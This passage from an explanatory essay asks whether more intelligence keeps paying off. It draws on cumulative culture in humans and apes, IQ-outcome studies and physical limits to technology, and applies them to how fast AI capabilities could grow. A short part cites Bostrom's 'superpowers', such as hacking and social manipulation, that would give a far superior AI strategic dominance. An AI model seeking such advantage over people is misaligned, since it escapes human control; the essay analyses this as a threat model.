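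Ngo supports this last possibility with a calculation much like the one for long tasks. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through ten learners on average before somebody gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through twenty. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) models how accurate copying lets traditions build up, and Ngo takes it to mean that the value of culture rises exponentially with accuracy. But because some skills are harder to copy than others, a species that was getting better at copying would have kept the easy skills first and the hard ones later, which would have spread the effect over time.

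For the second question, Ngo gives the example of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. Many researchers dismissed them after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969. While an idea like this goes unused, computers keep getting cheaper. Whoever tries it later has far more computing power than its inventors had, so the delay may make the jump bigger. Developers also don't understand their models in detail, which makes it easier to miss something important.

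These numbers are rough guesses, and Ngo says that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. Thirty percent also seems too harsh a test for Christiano's reply, which requires developers to notice and keep useful changes they come across, not to find every good idea promptly. Companies that sell AI have a strong incentive to keep such changes. People can also cover for an AI's missing abilities while it does the rest of a job, as Ngo points out, whereas an animal with one serious weakness soon dies. An AI missing one important piece could therefore already be quite useful, and adding the piece would change less.

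### Knowledge that builds up

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a rival explanation of human success. He attributes the gap between people and apes to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones knew and adds to it. After enough generations, people know far more than anyone could have invented alone. Other animals also learn from one another, but in their 2015 review, *Human cumulative culture*, Dean, Vale and colleagues conclude that only human culture is unambiguously cumulative.

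Some of Henrich's best evidence comes from European explorers, who had large brains and good educations. Many died in places where local people lived comfortably, because the explorers didn't know how to find or prepare the food there. On his account, human intelligence is also partly a product of culture. Once people had learned to cook and grind food, they could live with smaller stomachs and feed larger brains. Larger brains then let people learn more and add to their culture.

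If Henrich is right, much of what looks like individual intelligence is knowledge passed down from others. Most people can learn to multiply with Arabic numerals, though few would have invented them. AI Impacts raises a similar doubt about the argument from human ancestors, asking whether people succeed through better individual minds or better groups.

### Toddlers and apes

Experiments offer some support for this view. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether children are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. According to Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills*, they gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children of about two and a half. The children couldn't read yet and hadn't been to school. Some tests were about the physical world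 and others about dealing with people.

The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did much better than both kinds of ape on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for taking part in a culture, and that people don't simply have more general intelligence than other apes.

This is decent evidence that social skills come first, but not that people and chimpanzees are equally able to solve physical problems. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children still had many years of brain development ahead of them. The tests may also be too coarse to detect important differences. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about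 as well as apes. Ravens have since done so too (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*). Either brain size matters very little among these animals or the tests miss much of what a larger brain is good for.

### The puzzle box

Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) later studied culture more directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They built a box with three stages, each depending on the one before. Pushing a door sideways released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple. Turning a dial let the door slide further still and released a grape. Children instead got stickers, which became larger and more attractive at each stage.

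The researchers gave the box to groups of animals and children, so that anyone who solved a stage could pass the solution on:

| Participants | Time with the box | Reached stage 2 only | Reached stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 chimpanzees in 4 groups | 30 hours per group | 4 | 1 |
| Capuchin monkeys (22 in one year, 18 the next) | 53 hours | 2 | 0 |
| 35 children aged 3 and 4, in 8 groups | 2.5 hours | 4 | 15 |

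In four other groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to solve all three stages and then put her back. Her companions did little better than the untrained groups. They were probably motivated, because many chimpanzees poked stalks through the holes in the box to try to reach the best food.

Only the children taught each other. The researchers counted 23 instances, such as "push that button there". Children also gave away stickers 215 times, while no chimpanzee or monkey voluntarily gave another any food. All 15 children who reached the last stage had received instruction, received a gift or mostly copied what others did. This was true of only one of the eight children who solved nothing. Theft, bullying by dominant animals and lack of interest in low-ranking inventors didn't explain the animals' failure.

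Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity explained why the children did better than the chimpanzees. But they hadn't checked whether a child could solve the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, found that children can reach the last stage without any help. So solving the box doesn't require cumulative culture in the full sense of knowledge beyond what one individual could invent. The chimpanzees' failure may therefore be partly a failure of individual problem-solving, which fits the argument from human ancestors better than it fits Henrich's account.

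Chimpanzees may also have a little cumulative culture. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says the results don't show that chimpanzees lack it entirely. She points out that they can imitate and behave generously, and that there is some evidence of teaching when they crack nuts. If she is right, people and chimpanzees differ in degree, but that difference could still determine whether knowledge builds up or dies out.

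### A model of skill and population

Henrich published a model in 2004 in which this happens. Everyone in a group of $N$ people tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Copying is hard, so the typical learner falls short by an amount $\alpha$. But learners guess and make mistakes in different ways, with a spread of $\beta$, so occasionally someone ends up better than the person they copied and becomes the next generation's example. The more learners there are, the better the luckiest of them is likely to be.

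Henrich used a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail, for which the best of $N$ learners is expected to beat the typical one by $\beta(0.577 + \ln N)$. The average change in skill per generation is then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Skill grows if the gain from lucky learners is larger than the loss in copying. Setting the change to zero gives the smallest population that can keep a skill from declining:

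$$N^{*} = e^{\,\alpha/\beta \,-\, 0.577}$$

| $\alpha/\beta$ | Population needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |

Lowering $\alpha/\beta$ by one, whether through better teaching or bolder experiments, cuts the population needed by almost two thirds. In a group of 400 people, skill falls by $0.43\beta$ per generation when $\alpha/\beta$ is 7 and rises by $0.57\beta$ when it is 6. After a hundred generations, two such groups that started with equal skill would be $100\beta$ apart. In this case, a small change in ability greatly changes what a group eventually achieves, because it turns a loss in every generation into a gain.

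Each additional person adds less skill than the one before. Doubling the population adds about $0.69\beta$ to the group's gain in skill per generation, whether it grows from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million. But if better skills let the land support more people, a group that passes the threshold gains skill faster and faster, because the larger population raises skill further.

Harder skills have a larger $\alpha$, so a group that shrinks should lose its hardest skills and keep the simple ones. Henrich argued that this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, whose tools were much simpler than those on the mainland. They no longer made bone tools or ate fish, though their ancestors had done both. In the model, 4,000 people can keep only skills whose $\alpha/\beta$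 is below about 8.9.

The anthropologist Dwight Read disputed this interpretation in 2006. He argued that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived, in which case they gave up tools they didn't need. He also argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on their environment than on the size of their population. The timing also fits Henrich's explanation poorly, because bone tools and fishing disappeared thousands of years after the island was cut off. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly that the archaeological evidence doesn't show that population size drives cultural complexity.

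The model also assumes that learners can identify the best person in the whole population and get close enough to copy them. This is plausible in a camp of 50, but much less so across an island. Nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for early humans, so the populations in the table are only illustrations. The existence of a threshold depends less on the details, because whenever knowledge is both lost and gained, a small change in either rate can switch it from shrinking to growing.

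### Whether the same thing could happen to AI

If culture explains the human jump, that jump may be a poor guide to AI. Quintin Pope argues this in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), where a "sharp left turn" means a sudden, large gain in an AI's abilities. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only slight changes in genes carry over. Humans got around this by passing on what they had learned. Pope thinks that evolution's wastefulness explains the whole jump, and that AI training wastes far less learning.

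*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* disputes Pope's account of the history. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that many animals do it. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which could help it imitate its parents. If the means of passing on knowledge existed long before humans, Pope still has to explain why knowledge didn't start to build up earlier. The cause of the later buildup might have been fire, language, or a separate process in which ideas themselves compete and spread.

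The reply illustrates this with a fantasy world in which reciting one exact string of 128 bits casts a useful spell. Apes there might have been able to pass on 128 bits for millions of years, but nothing would happen until one of them stumbled on the right string. Such a jump could come without warning. The reply claims only that nobody knows enough to rule out a similar jump in human history. That seems right, but the same uncertainty means that human evolution doesn't prove AI will make such a jump.

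Unlike apes, AI systems start with an enormous store of human writing, which they learn from before anyone uses them. One participant in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* doubts that someone with modern computers and training methods in 1950, but no internet to train on, could have got a language model to do very much. AI has therefore already had much of the benefit of cumulative culture, and another gain of the same kind would have to come from what AI systems add to that store.

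### Vinding's claim that the step can't happen twice

The writer Magnus Vinding goes further than Pope. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, he argues that humans have two things that chimpanzees lack entirely. They have symbolic language, in which they can state and develop theories, and technology that each generation improves. Once a species has both, he says, it can only extend them. For example, people can go from having no theory of evolution to modern biology only once. Astronomers can already predict the positions of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve their predictions only slightly.

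Vinding adds that most of this change happened between early and modern humans, over thousands of years, through exchanges among many people. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to expect one improved machine to surpass everyone else the way humans surpassed chimpanzees.

His point about understanding is a good one. People can use physics and economics to reason about machines far more capable than themselves, while chimpanzees can't reason about human politics at all. But people often understand how something works without being able to control it. Biologists understand the basics of how cells age and turn cancerous, yet people still die of old age and cancer. Better control could therefore matter a great deal even if only small advances in theory remain.

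It is also hard to say what counts as a step from zero to one. AI Impacts points out that every new kind of thing starts at zero on some measure, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand. A digital mind that could copy itself in a few minutes, with everything it had learned, would have an ability no human has had. One could call this a new step from zero to one or just a faster form of teaching, but neither label determines how much difference the ability would make. AI Impacts doubts that such firsts often matter much, since an important one should also bring a jump in some broader measure that people already track, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

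The *If Anyone Builds It* website gives reasons to expect further thresholds. One is that feedback loops can make a small change decisive, as in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron sets off 0.99 others on average, a reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 43 left after a thousand rounds. At 1.01, it has about 21 billion. The average rises smoothly past one, and nothing new happens to any single neutron. An AI that helped to build a better AI might start such a loop. AI Impacts replies that feedback loops are common and very rarely grow fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world, so we need a specific reason to expect that this one would.

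Another possible threshold is gaining a missing ability. AIs might lack something that human ancestors already had, such as a good long-term memory or the ability to keep learning from experience, and fixing that could make all their other abilities much more useful. When the reply to Pope appeared in 2023, GPT-4 could be taught something in one conversation but wouldn't retain it in the next, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies if it can't pass it on. People don't have this weakness, so Vinding's claim about human abilities wouldn't rule out a jump in AI abilities from fixing it.

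Both replies show that another threshold is possible, but not where it would be. According to the website itself, nobody knows how far away the next threshold is, because nobody knows exactly what happened to human ancestors.

### Whether evolution stopped because returns ran out

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from human evolution. They argue that if intelligence brought humans such success, natural selection should have kept increasing it until more intelligence stopped helping. Because selection produced only human-level intelligence, they conclude that returns beyond that level must be low.

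But selection stops favouring larger brains once the harm from further growth matches the benefit, and the benefit can still be large at that point. Suppose each extra 100 grams of brain raises the number of surviving children by 2%, however large the brain already is. Suppose the harm from the first 100 grams lowers that number by 1%, from the next 100 by 2%, and from the next by 3%. Selection then stops favouring larger brains after the first 100 grams, although returns haven't diminished.

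A larger brain is a severe burden on the body. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a brain uses about a fifth of an adult's energy at rest. If the brain grew by half and used energy at the same rate, a person would need about 10% more food and could starve in a bad year. For a machine, the same increase would be about 10 watts, which costs roughly $13 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. We can therefore infer very little from the food needs that limit brain size about when more computing power stops being worth the electricity.

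Selection also responds to only part of the benefit that intelligence brings to humanity. Someone who invents a better spear helps everybody who copies it, including people who compete with the inventor's children. Others can use the invention without burning the extra calories that a more intelligent brain needs. So selection could stop well short of the intelligence that would be best for the group.

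Selection may also have had too little time to make humans much smarter. Estimates of when language began vary widely, but some put it as recently as 50,000 to 150,000 years ago, and farming and writing are much younger. This is consistent with Bostrom's suggestion that humans are about the least intelligent species that could have started a civilisation. The first species intelligent enough to start one would fill the world in a few thousand years, long before selection could make it much smarter.

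The argument does provide weak evidence that few small changes to the human brain would make people far more intelligent without a bigger brain, more food or worse health. If such a change existed, one might expect natural selection to have produced it by now. But engineers aren't limited to small changes to an ape's brain, and their intermediate designs don't have to survive and reproduce.

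## What differences in ability among people show

The comparison between humans and other apes is a single case, but researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of living people. They have tested people's ability in youth and checked decades later what they had earned, published or invented. If extra intelligence stopped helping near the human level, the most able people should achieve little more than people of somewhat lower ability.

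### What an IQ score can show

An IQ score only ranks a person against others of the same age, so someone who scores 130 doesn't have 30% more intelligence than someone who scores 100. A person who does better than 84% of their age group scores about 115, and one who does better than 98% scores about 130.

The shape of a graph of results against ability depends on the scale used for ability. Going from the 50th to the 60th percentile takes about 4 IQ points, but going from the 89th to the 99th takes more than 16. An outcome that rises in a straight line with IQ points will therefore curve upwards near the top on a graph against percentiles. But changing the scale cannot turn a steady rise into a plateau. So IQ data can help show whether more ability still brings better results near the top, though not how fast returns grow in any absolute sense.

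### Results across the whole population

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no threshold above which a higher IQ stopped helping, although many people believe that it makes no further difference, or even does harm, above about 100 or 120. They used four long-running studies of representative groups in the United States and Britain, with 48,558 people in total. People with higher scores in youth did better on most later measures of work, education, health and social life. A straight line described nearly all of these relationships well. It explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variation among people, depending on the outcome, and a curve explained only 0.1% more on average.

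In an informal study, Clearer Thinking similarly found that the strength of the relationship between IQ and most outcomes differed only slightly among low, average and high scorers. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* (2023), however, reports that people of average ability had more debt than those at either end. Savings rose exponentially with ability, but this effect was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for income. Czerwinski (2025) warns that if more and less intelligent people interpret questionnaire items differently, their answers could distort or even hide the shape of the curve.

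Representative samples also contain very few exceptional people. Of 48,558 people, only about five would be in the top 0.01%.

### Differences within the top 1%

Much of the best evidence on very able people comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Ordinary school tests can't rank very able children, because many of them get nearly every question right. The study's organisers therefore invited children who had scored in the top few percent at school to take college entrance exams such as the SAT, which were hard enough to spread out their scores (Lubinski, 2001). More than 6,000 people have taken part.

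The top 1% covers a wide range of IQs. It starts at about 135, and the top 0.01% starts at about 156. That 21-point gap is the same as the gap between an average person and someone at the 92nd percentile.

Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1% into quarters by their SAT scores at age 13 and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. They conclude that the supposed threshold is an illusion that disappears in a well-designed study. In one comparison, 13.2% of the top quarter had a patent and 10.5% had an income at or above the 95th percentile. Both figures were 4.8% for the bottom quarter.

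Achievements seem to keep rising with ability, even near the top of the range. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) report that in a sample of people who had scored in the top 0.01%, 15% held a patent, 44% had a doctorate and 7.5% had tenure at a research-intensive university. According to *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades* (2015), 4.1% of people in two less selective groups had tenure at a major research university. The groups grew up at different times, so this comparison is rough.

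In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01% on an exam before they were 13 with 586 graduate students in top-ranked American science, engineering and mathematics programmes. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were about equally successful, so the exam had picked out children who went on to do about as well as the adults whom leading universities chose.

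Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, studied 1,586 people in the top 1% and compared those with the same level of degree. Among people with bachelor's degrees, master's degrees and doctorates alike, those with higher childhood scores in mathematics were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. So the level of degree can't explain the whole difference. High scores might still help by getting children into better universities, since a doctorate from one university may lead to more opportunities than a doctorate from another.

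Much besides ability also matters at this level. *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (Robertson, Smeets and colleagues, 2010) rejects the idea of a threshold but finds that interests and preferred ways of living also affect what gifted people achieve. *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings* (Gensowski, 2014) finds that education and personality substantially affected lifetime earnings even among high-IQ people.

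### Inventors in Finland

The Finnish military gives an ability test to its conscripts, who make up about four fifths of the country's young men. In *The social origins and IQ of inventors*, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2017) matched the scores with European patent records. They used the visuospatial part of the test, in which conscripts complete patterns, because they think it best reflects innate ability. Men with the very highest scores were five to six times as likely to become inventors as men with scores in the middle. The chance rose most steeply near the top, though some of that steepness comes from plotting it against percentiles.

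Aghion and colleagues also estimated how the chance of entering three occupations would change if everybody had a very high IQ or a very well-paid father:

| Occupation | Everyone in the top tenth by IQ | Every father in the top tenth by income |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor | +183% | about +30% |
| Doctor | +86% | +72% |
| Lawyer | no change | +78% |

The returns to ability thus depend heavily on the occupation, even within one country and on one test. The result for lawyers may partly reflect the choice of test, since completing patterns has little to do with arguing a case. The estimates also don't show what would happen if everybody became that able. Many of the new inventors would be competing to make the same inventions, and medical schools would still have a limited number of places.

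Family background is a serious rival explanation for who becomes an inventor. In *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1.45 million Finns, children of the highest-paid parents were about ten times as likely to invent as children of the lowest-paid. Accounting for the parents' education removed much of this gap. To test whether education itself was responsible, the economists used how far the parents had lived from a university at age 19. Distance affects whether someone gets a degree but should have little to do with their children's talent. The results suggested that having educated parents makes a child much more likely to invent.

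However, when Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age in their 2017 work, IQ still predicted which of them would invent, even though brothers share most of their family background. Background and ability also reinforced each other. Boys from the richest families were more likely to invent than boys from the poorest fifth, and this gap was more than three times as large among boys with IQs in the top 5% as among boys with average IQs.

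### The plateau among top earners in Sweden

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found an apparent limit to the usefulness of intelligence. They compared the conscription test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average scores rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers' conclusion that extreme success is "more likely driven by family resources or luck than by ability".

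This plateau doesn't mean that being more able stops raising a person's wages. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able the highly paid are, which is a different matter from how well the highly able are paid. Suppose that a country has 1,000 people of ordinary ability and 100 very able ones:

| | Ordinary ability | Very able | Very able as a share of the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach good pay | 100 of 1,000 | 50 of 100 | one third |
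| Reach enormous pay | 10 of 1,000 | 5 of 100 | one third |

A very able person is five times as likely as an ordinary one to reach either tier of earners. But because very able people make up a third of both tiers, someone who looks only at the earners sees a plateau.

Luck can even make people at the very top less able, on average, than those just below them. The blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which early success makes later success more likely. The most skilled people do well anyway, so a lucky start adds little for them. Moderately skilled people are much more numerous, and those who get a lucky start come to dominate the highest ranks.

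The plateau may also be peculiar to Sweden. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish men of the same age and a similar military test. For the lower 90% of earners, his curve closely resembles the Swedish one, but among the top tenth it gets steeper instead of flattening. The average man in the top 1% of earners scored at the 80th percentile on the test, 12 percentiles above the average man at the 90th percentile of earnings. Terviö also looked at average earnings at each level of ability, and found that they rose all the way up.

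He couldn't explain why the countries differ. Top earners might report more of their income as capital gains in one country than the other, or future top earners in Sweden might have made less effort on the test. His paper is a preliminary draft, but its sample is several times larger than the Swedish study's. His results and the higher incomes in the top quarter of the American study make a general plateau in wages look doubtful. The evidence that invention keeps rising with ability is stronger, because it comes from two countries and doesn't require inferring how wages change with ability from the average ability at each wage level.

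### From an ordinary person to Einstein

These comparisons are all among people, and Yudkowsky thinks people are nearly identical on any objective scale of intelligence. As Alexander describes this view in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee is immense and the step from an ordinary person to Einstein is trivial, whether measured by neurons, brain structure or the amount of evolution it took. Most of us imagine the two steps as about equal. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that needed decades to get from a mouse's level to an ordinary person's might pass Einstein a day later.

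Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of the board game Go. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game, and six months later one beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But Katja Grace collected the history of many such tasks and found that progress on most of them was slower. Chess programs, for example, took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

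Alexander considers several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data. Grace attributes the differences in ability among people to harmful mutations. Breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. Alexander thinks this leaves the main puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still seems far larger than any gap among people.

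In his 2017 post, Alexander suggests that brains may be badly suited to chess. He imagines a girl with a powerful computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of blocks inside the game, but it will be extremely slow. Weak chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while masters can use more of the brain's real power. This would also explain why people differ so much at mental arithmetic. But it seems to fit driving less well, because brains evolved to recognise objects and steer around them, yet self-driving cars at the time seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

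Computers may also end up in the human range on average because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. Alexander finds it surprising that this would happen so often. One of his readers suggested that it does because people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out tasks like compiling spreadsheets.

Finally, the human range may really be enormous. On an imaginary scale that puts mice at 10, chimpanzees at 20 and Einstein at 200, an ordinary person might be at 100. A steadily improving AI would then spend most of its time between the dullest person and Einstein. Alexander leans towards this explanation, though he admits he just can't think of a better one. It also worries him, because if evolution got from apes to Einstein so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works.

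The two scales are hard to test against each other because intelligence has no natural unit. Alexander's nearest substitute compares brain size with body size, and gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2). The gap between Einstein and an ordinary person also depends on the task. It may be close to zero for recognising a face, but it is huge for finding a new theory of gravity. If such small differences between brains produce such large differences in physics, that is some evidence that returns are steep, at least in physics.

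### Extending the curve beyond people

The studies give fairly good evidence that more ability still helps at the top of the human range, up to about one person in 10,000. They can't show where the curve bends after that. For example, suppose that the benefit of having an IQ $x$ points above 100 is proportional to

$$x - c\,x^2$$

and that a straight line explains 10% of the variation in some outcome. If $c$ is 0.0047, allowing for the bend explains another 0.1%, the average that Brown and colleagues found and considered practically insignificant. Yet this curve reaches its peak at an IQ of about 206, and more intelligence would do harm after that. A curve that bends upwards by the same amount would explain just as much, and its slope at 206 would be twice its slope at 100. Data from ordinary people barely constrain which of these is closer to the truth.

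Differences among people are also an imperfect guide to AI. People with high IQs still have one body, a normal lifespan and about as many working hours as everyone else, so the studies show only the benefit of being cleverer within those limits. A capable AI system could run as thousands of copies at once. But it might be brilliant at mathematics and poor at something most people find easy, in which case an IQ score would be little guide to what it could achieve.

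### The cleverest people don't hold the most power

The people with the highest intelligence scores do not seem to run most countries and companies, as we would expect if intelligence reliably brought power. Keuschnigg's university reports that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their cognitive ability (Linköping University, 2023). In the two American groups of gifted children, 4.1% went on to hold tenured research posts and only 2.3% became top executives. The share who became executives is probably still far higher than in the general population.

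This is good evidence that a modest lead on such tests doesn't give anyone control over others. Someone with an ability found in one person in 10,000 has about 800,000 equals worldwide, and many of them would rather do mathematics than run for office. Winning office or running a company also takes ambition, allies and social skill, which IQ tests hardly measure. Terviö found that a test of traits such as self-confidence and interest in leadership was related to earnings about as closely as the cognitive test was. If intelligence is defined broadly as the ability to reach goals, some powerful people may be more intelligent than their IQ scores suggest.

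Differences in ability among people are much weaker evidence about a mind far outside the human range. As with people, the cleverest chimpanzee in a group doesn't necessarily lead it, since strength and allies matter too, but no chimpanzee has any say in what people do with its forest.

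## The argument from science and technology

A chimpanzee has no say over its forest mainly because people have chainsaws, rifles and roads. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with one. This is the basis of the main argument against a human ceiling. If people owe their position to inventions, then a mind that is better at inventing could achieve much more than its lead in thinking would suggest. In steps:

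1. Human power comes mainly from science and technology.
2. Science and technology come from thought.
3. Much remains to be discovered, and present technology is far from the limits that physics sets.
4. Once somebody has made a discovery, others can copy it and use it on a large scale.
5. So better thinkers would gain far more than their edge in thinking suggests.

### Where human power comes from

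Yudkowsky argues for the first two premises in *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped to found. He imagines how human ancestors might have looked five million years ago to someone watching them alongside lions and wolves. They were soft animals with no claws, armour or venom. To cut stone they would have needed steel, and their bodies couldn't produce steel or the heat to melt it. The idea that they might edit DNA would have seemed absurd, since fingers are far too big to handle it. Their descendants did all of this indirectly, by using each tool to make the next.

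He tells the story to people who think of intelligence as being good with books. They say intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". They ask where an AI would get money, although people invented money.

History supports the first premise well. The second is true only if "thought" includes much trial and error by many people over generations. The Chinese alchemists who discovered gunpowder were probably looking for medicines, and engineers built steam engines long before physicists could explain them properly. So the history of technology doesn't show what thinking could have achieved without centuries of tinkering.

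Bostrom includes technology research among six "superpowers" in *Superintelligence*. These are tasks, such as hacking and social manipulation, that would give an AI great strategic advantages if it far outperformed everybody else at them. An AI with a superpower in technology research could design new weapons or surveillance systems, for example. But Bostrom assumes a very large lead, so we can't infer from his list how much power a modest lead would bring.

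### How far technology is from its limits

Another essay called *The Power of Intelligence*, by a different author, questions the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans. Even a mind with unlimited memory and computing power would have to obey the laws of physics. For some technologies, we can calculate how far we are from the limits those laws set.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

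$$E = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-21} \text{ joules}$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and $T$ is room temperature, about 300 degrees above absolute zero. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip announced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts and performs about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it uses about $4.4 \times 10^{-13}$ joules per operation. If each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, that is about 150,000 times the minimum energy. Newer chips are more efficient, but still use far more than the minimum.

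Engineers may never get close to this limit. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that chips of the present kind could become only about 200 times more efficient, so going much further would require a different kind of hardware. Even the full improvement might add less capability than its size suggests. If capability grows with the logarithm of computing power, as Altman says, each tenfold increase adds the same amount, and a factor of 150,000 is only a little more than five such increases.

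Other technologies have less room to improve. A good silicon solar panel turns about a quarter of sunlight into electricity, and the theoretical limit for that type is about a third. We also can't work out from the laws of physics how many useful discoveries remain. People probably haven't made most of them after only a few centuries of modern science, but this is a guess, and research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out.

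### Why a small lead can be worth a lot

The fourth premise explains how a small advantage in thinking could have a large effect. Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and a slightly better research team finds a complete cure one year earlier than anyone else would have. If doctors could use it everywhere at once, the team's lead would save a million lives. That number depends on how many people the disease kills, not on how much cleverer the team was. In practice the number would be smaller, since new treatments take time to spread.

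Copying also means inventors don't keep all the benefit. If a rival can copy an invention within a month, the inventor's advantage lasts only a month, even though the world keeps the invention. The argument is therefore more convincing about impact than about power.

### The objection that thinking isn't enough

The most common objection is that scientists need experiments as well as intelligence. In his Wired essay *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kevin Kelly (2017) uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing papers. Experiments produce contradictory results, which call for more experiments, and scientists can't speed up a cell's metabolism. He says that even if the smartest physicists became a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic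 particles without a collider.

This last claim is too strong. In 1931 the physicist Paul Dirac predicted a particle like the electron but with a positive charge, because his equation combining quantum mechanics with relativity seemed to require one. Carl Anderson found it the next year in photographs of cosmic rays. Physicists needed the photographs to be sure, but Dirac had already worked out by reasoning that the particle might exist. Kelly doesn't doubt that a very capable AI could speed up science. He denies only that it could solve the major problems quickly by thought alone.

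Sosin similarly distinguishes two kinds of field, according to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, a short summary of Sosin's essay. Sosin expects AI to quickly dominate law, coding and mathematics, where the rules are consistent and reasoning can lead from the problem to the answer. In biology, materials and economics, progress depends on how fast people can test ideas in the world. Sosin still expects AI to matter about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though not overnight.

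### Amodei's list of limiting factors

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, accepts much of this objection but still expects very fast progress. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, suggests treating intelligence the way economists treat labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Likewise, extra intelligence is worth little when something else is scarce. He lists five things that could be:

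| Limiting factor | Example | What more intelligence could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments take months | Find ways to learn the same things from cells in a dish |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few collider results to choose between theories | Help to build a bigger collider sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors grow quickly in a chaotic system | Predict only slightly further ahead |
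| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to meet legal requirements | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

Most of these limits loosen over time, so Amodei expects other scarce inputs to hold intelligence back severely at first, then less as it finds ways around them.

He applies the list to biology and guesses that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of all progress in the field. He gives several reasons to think that intelligence limits the rate of these discoveries. A few researchers make most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known since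 the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but they took about 25 years to use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often have little funding.

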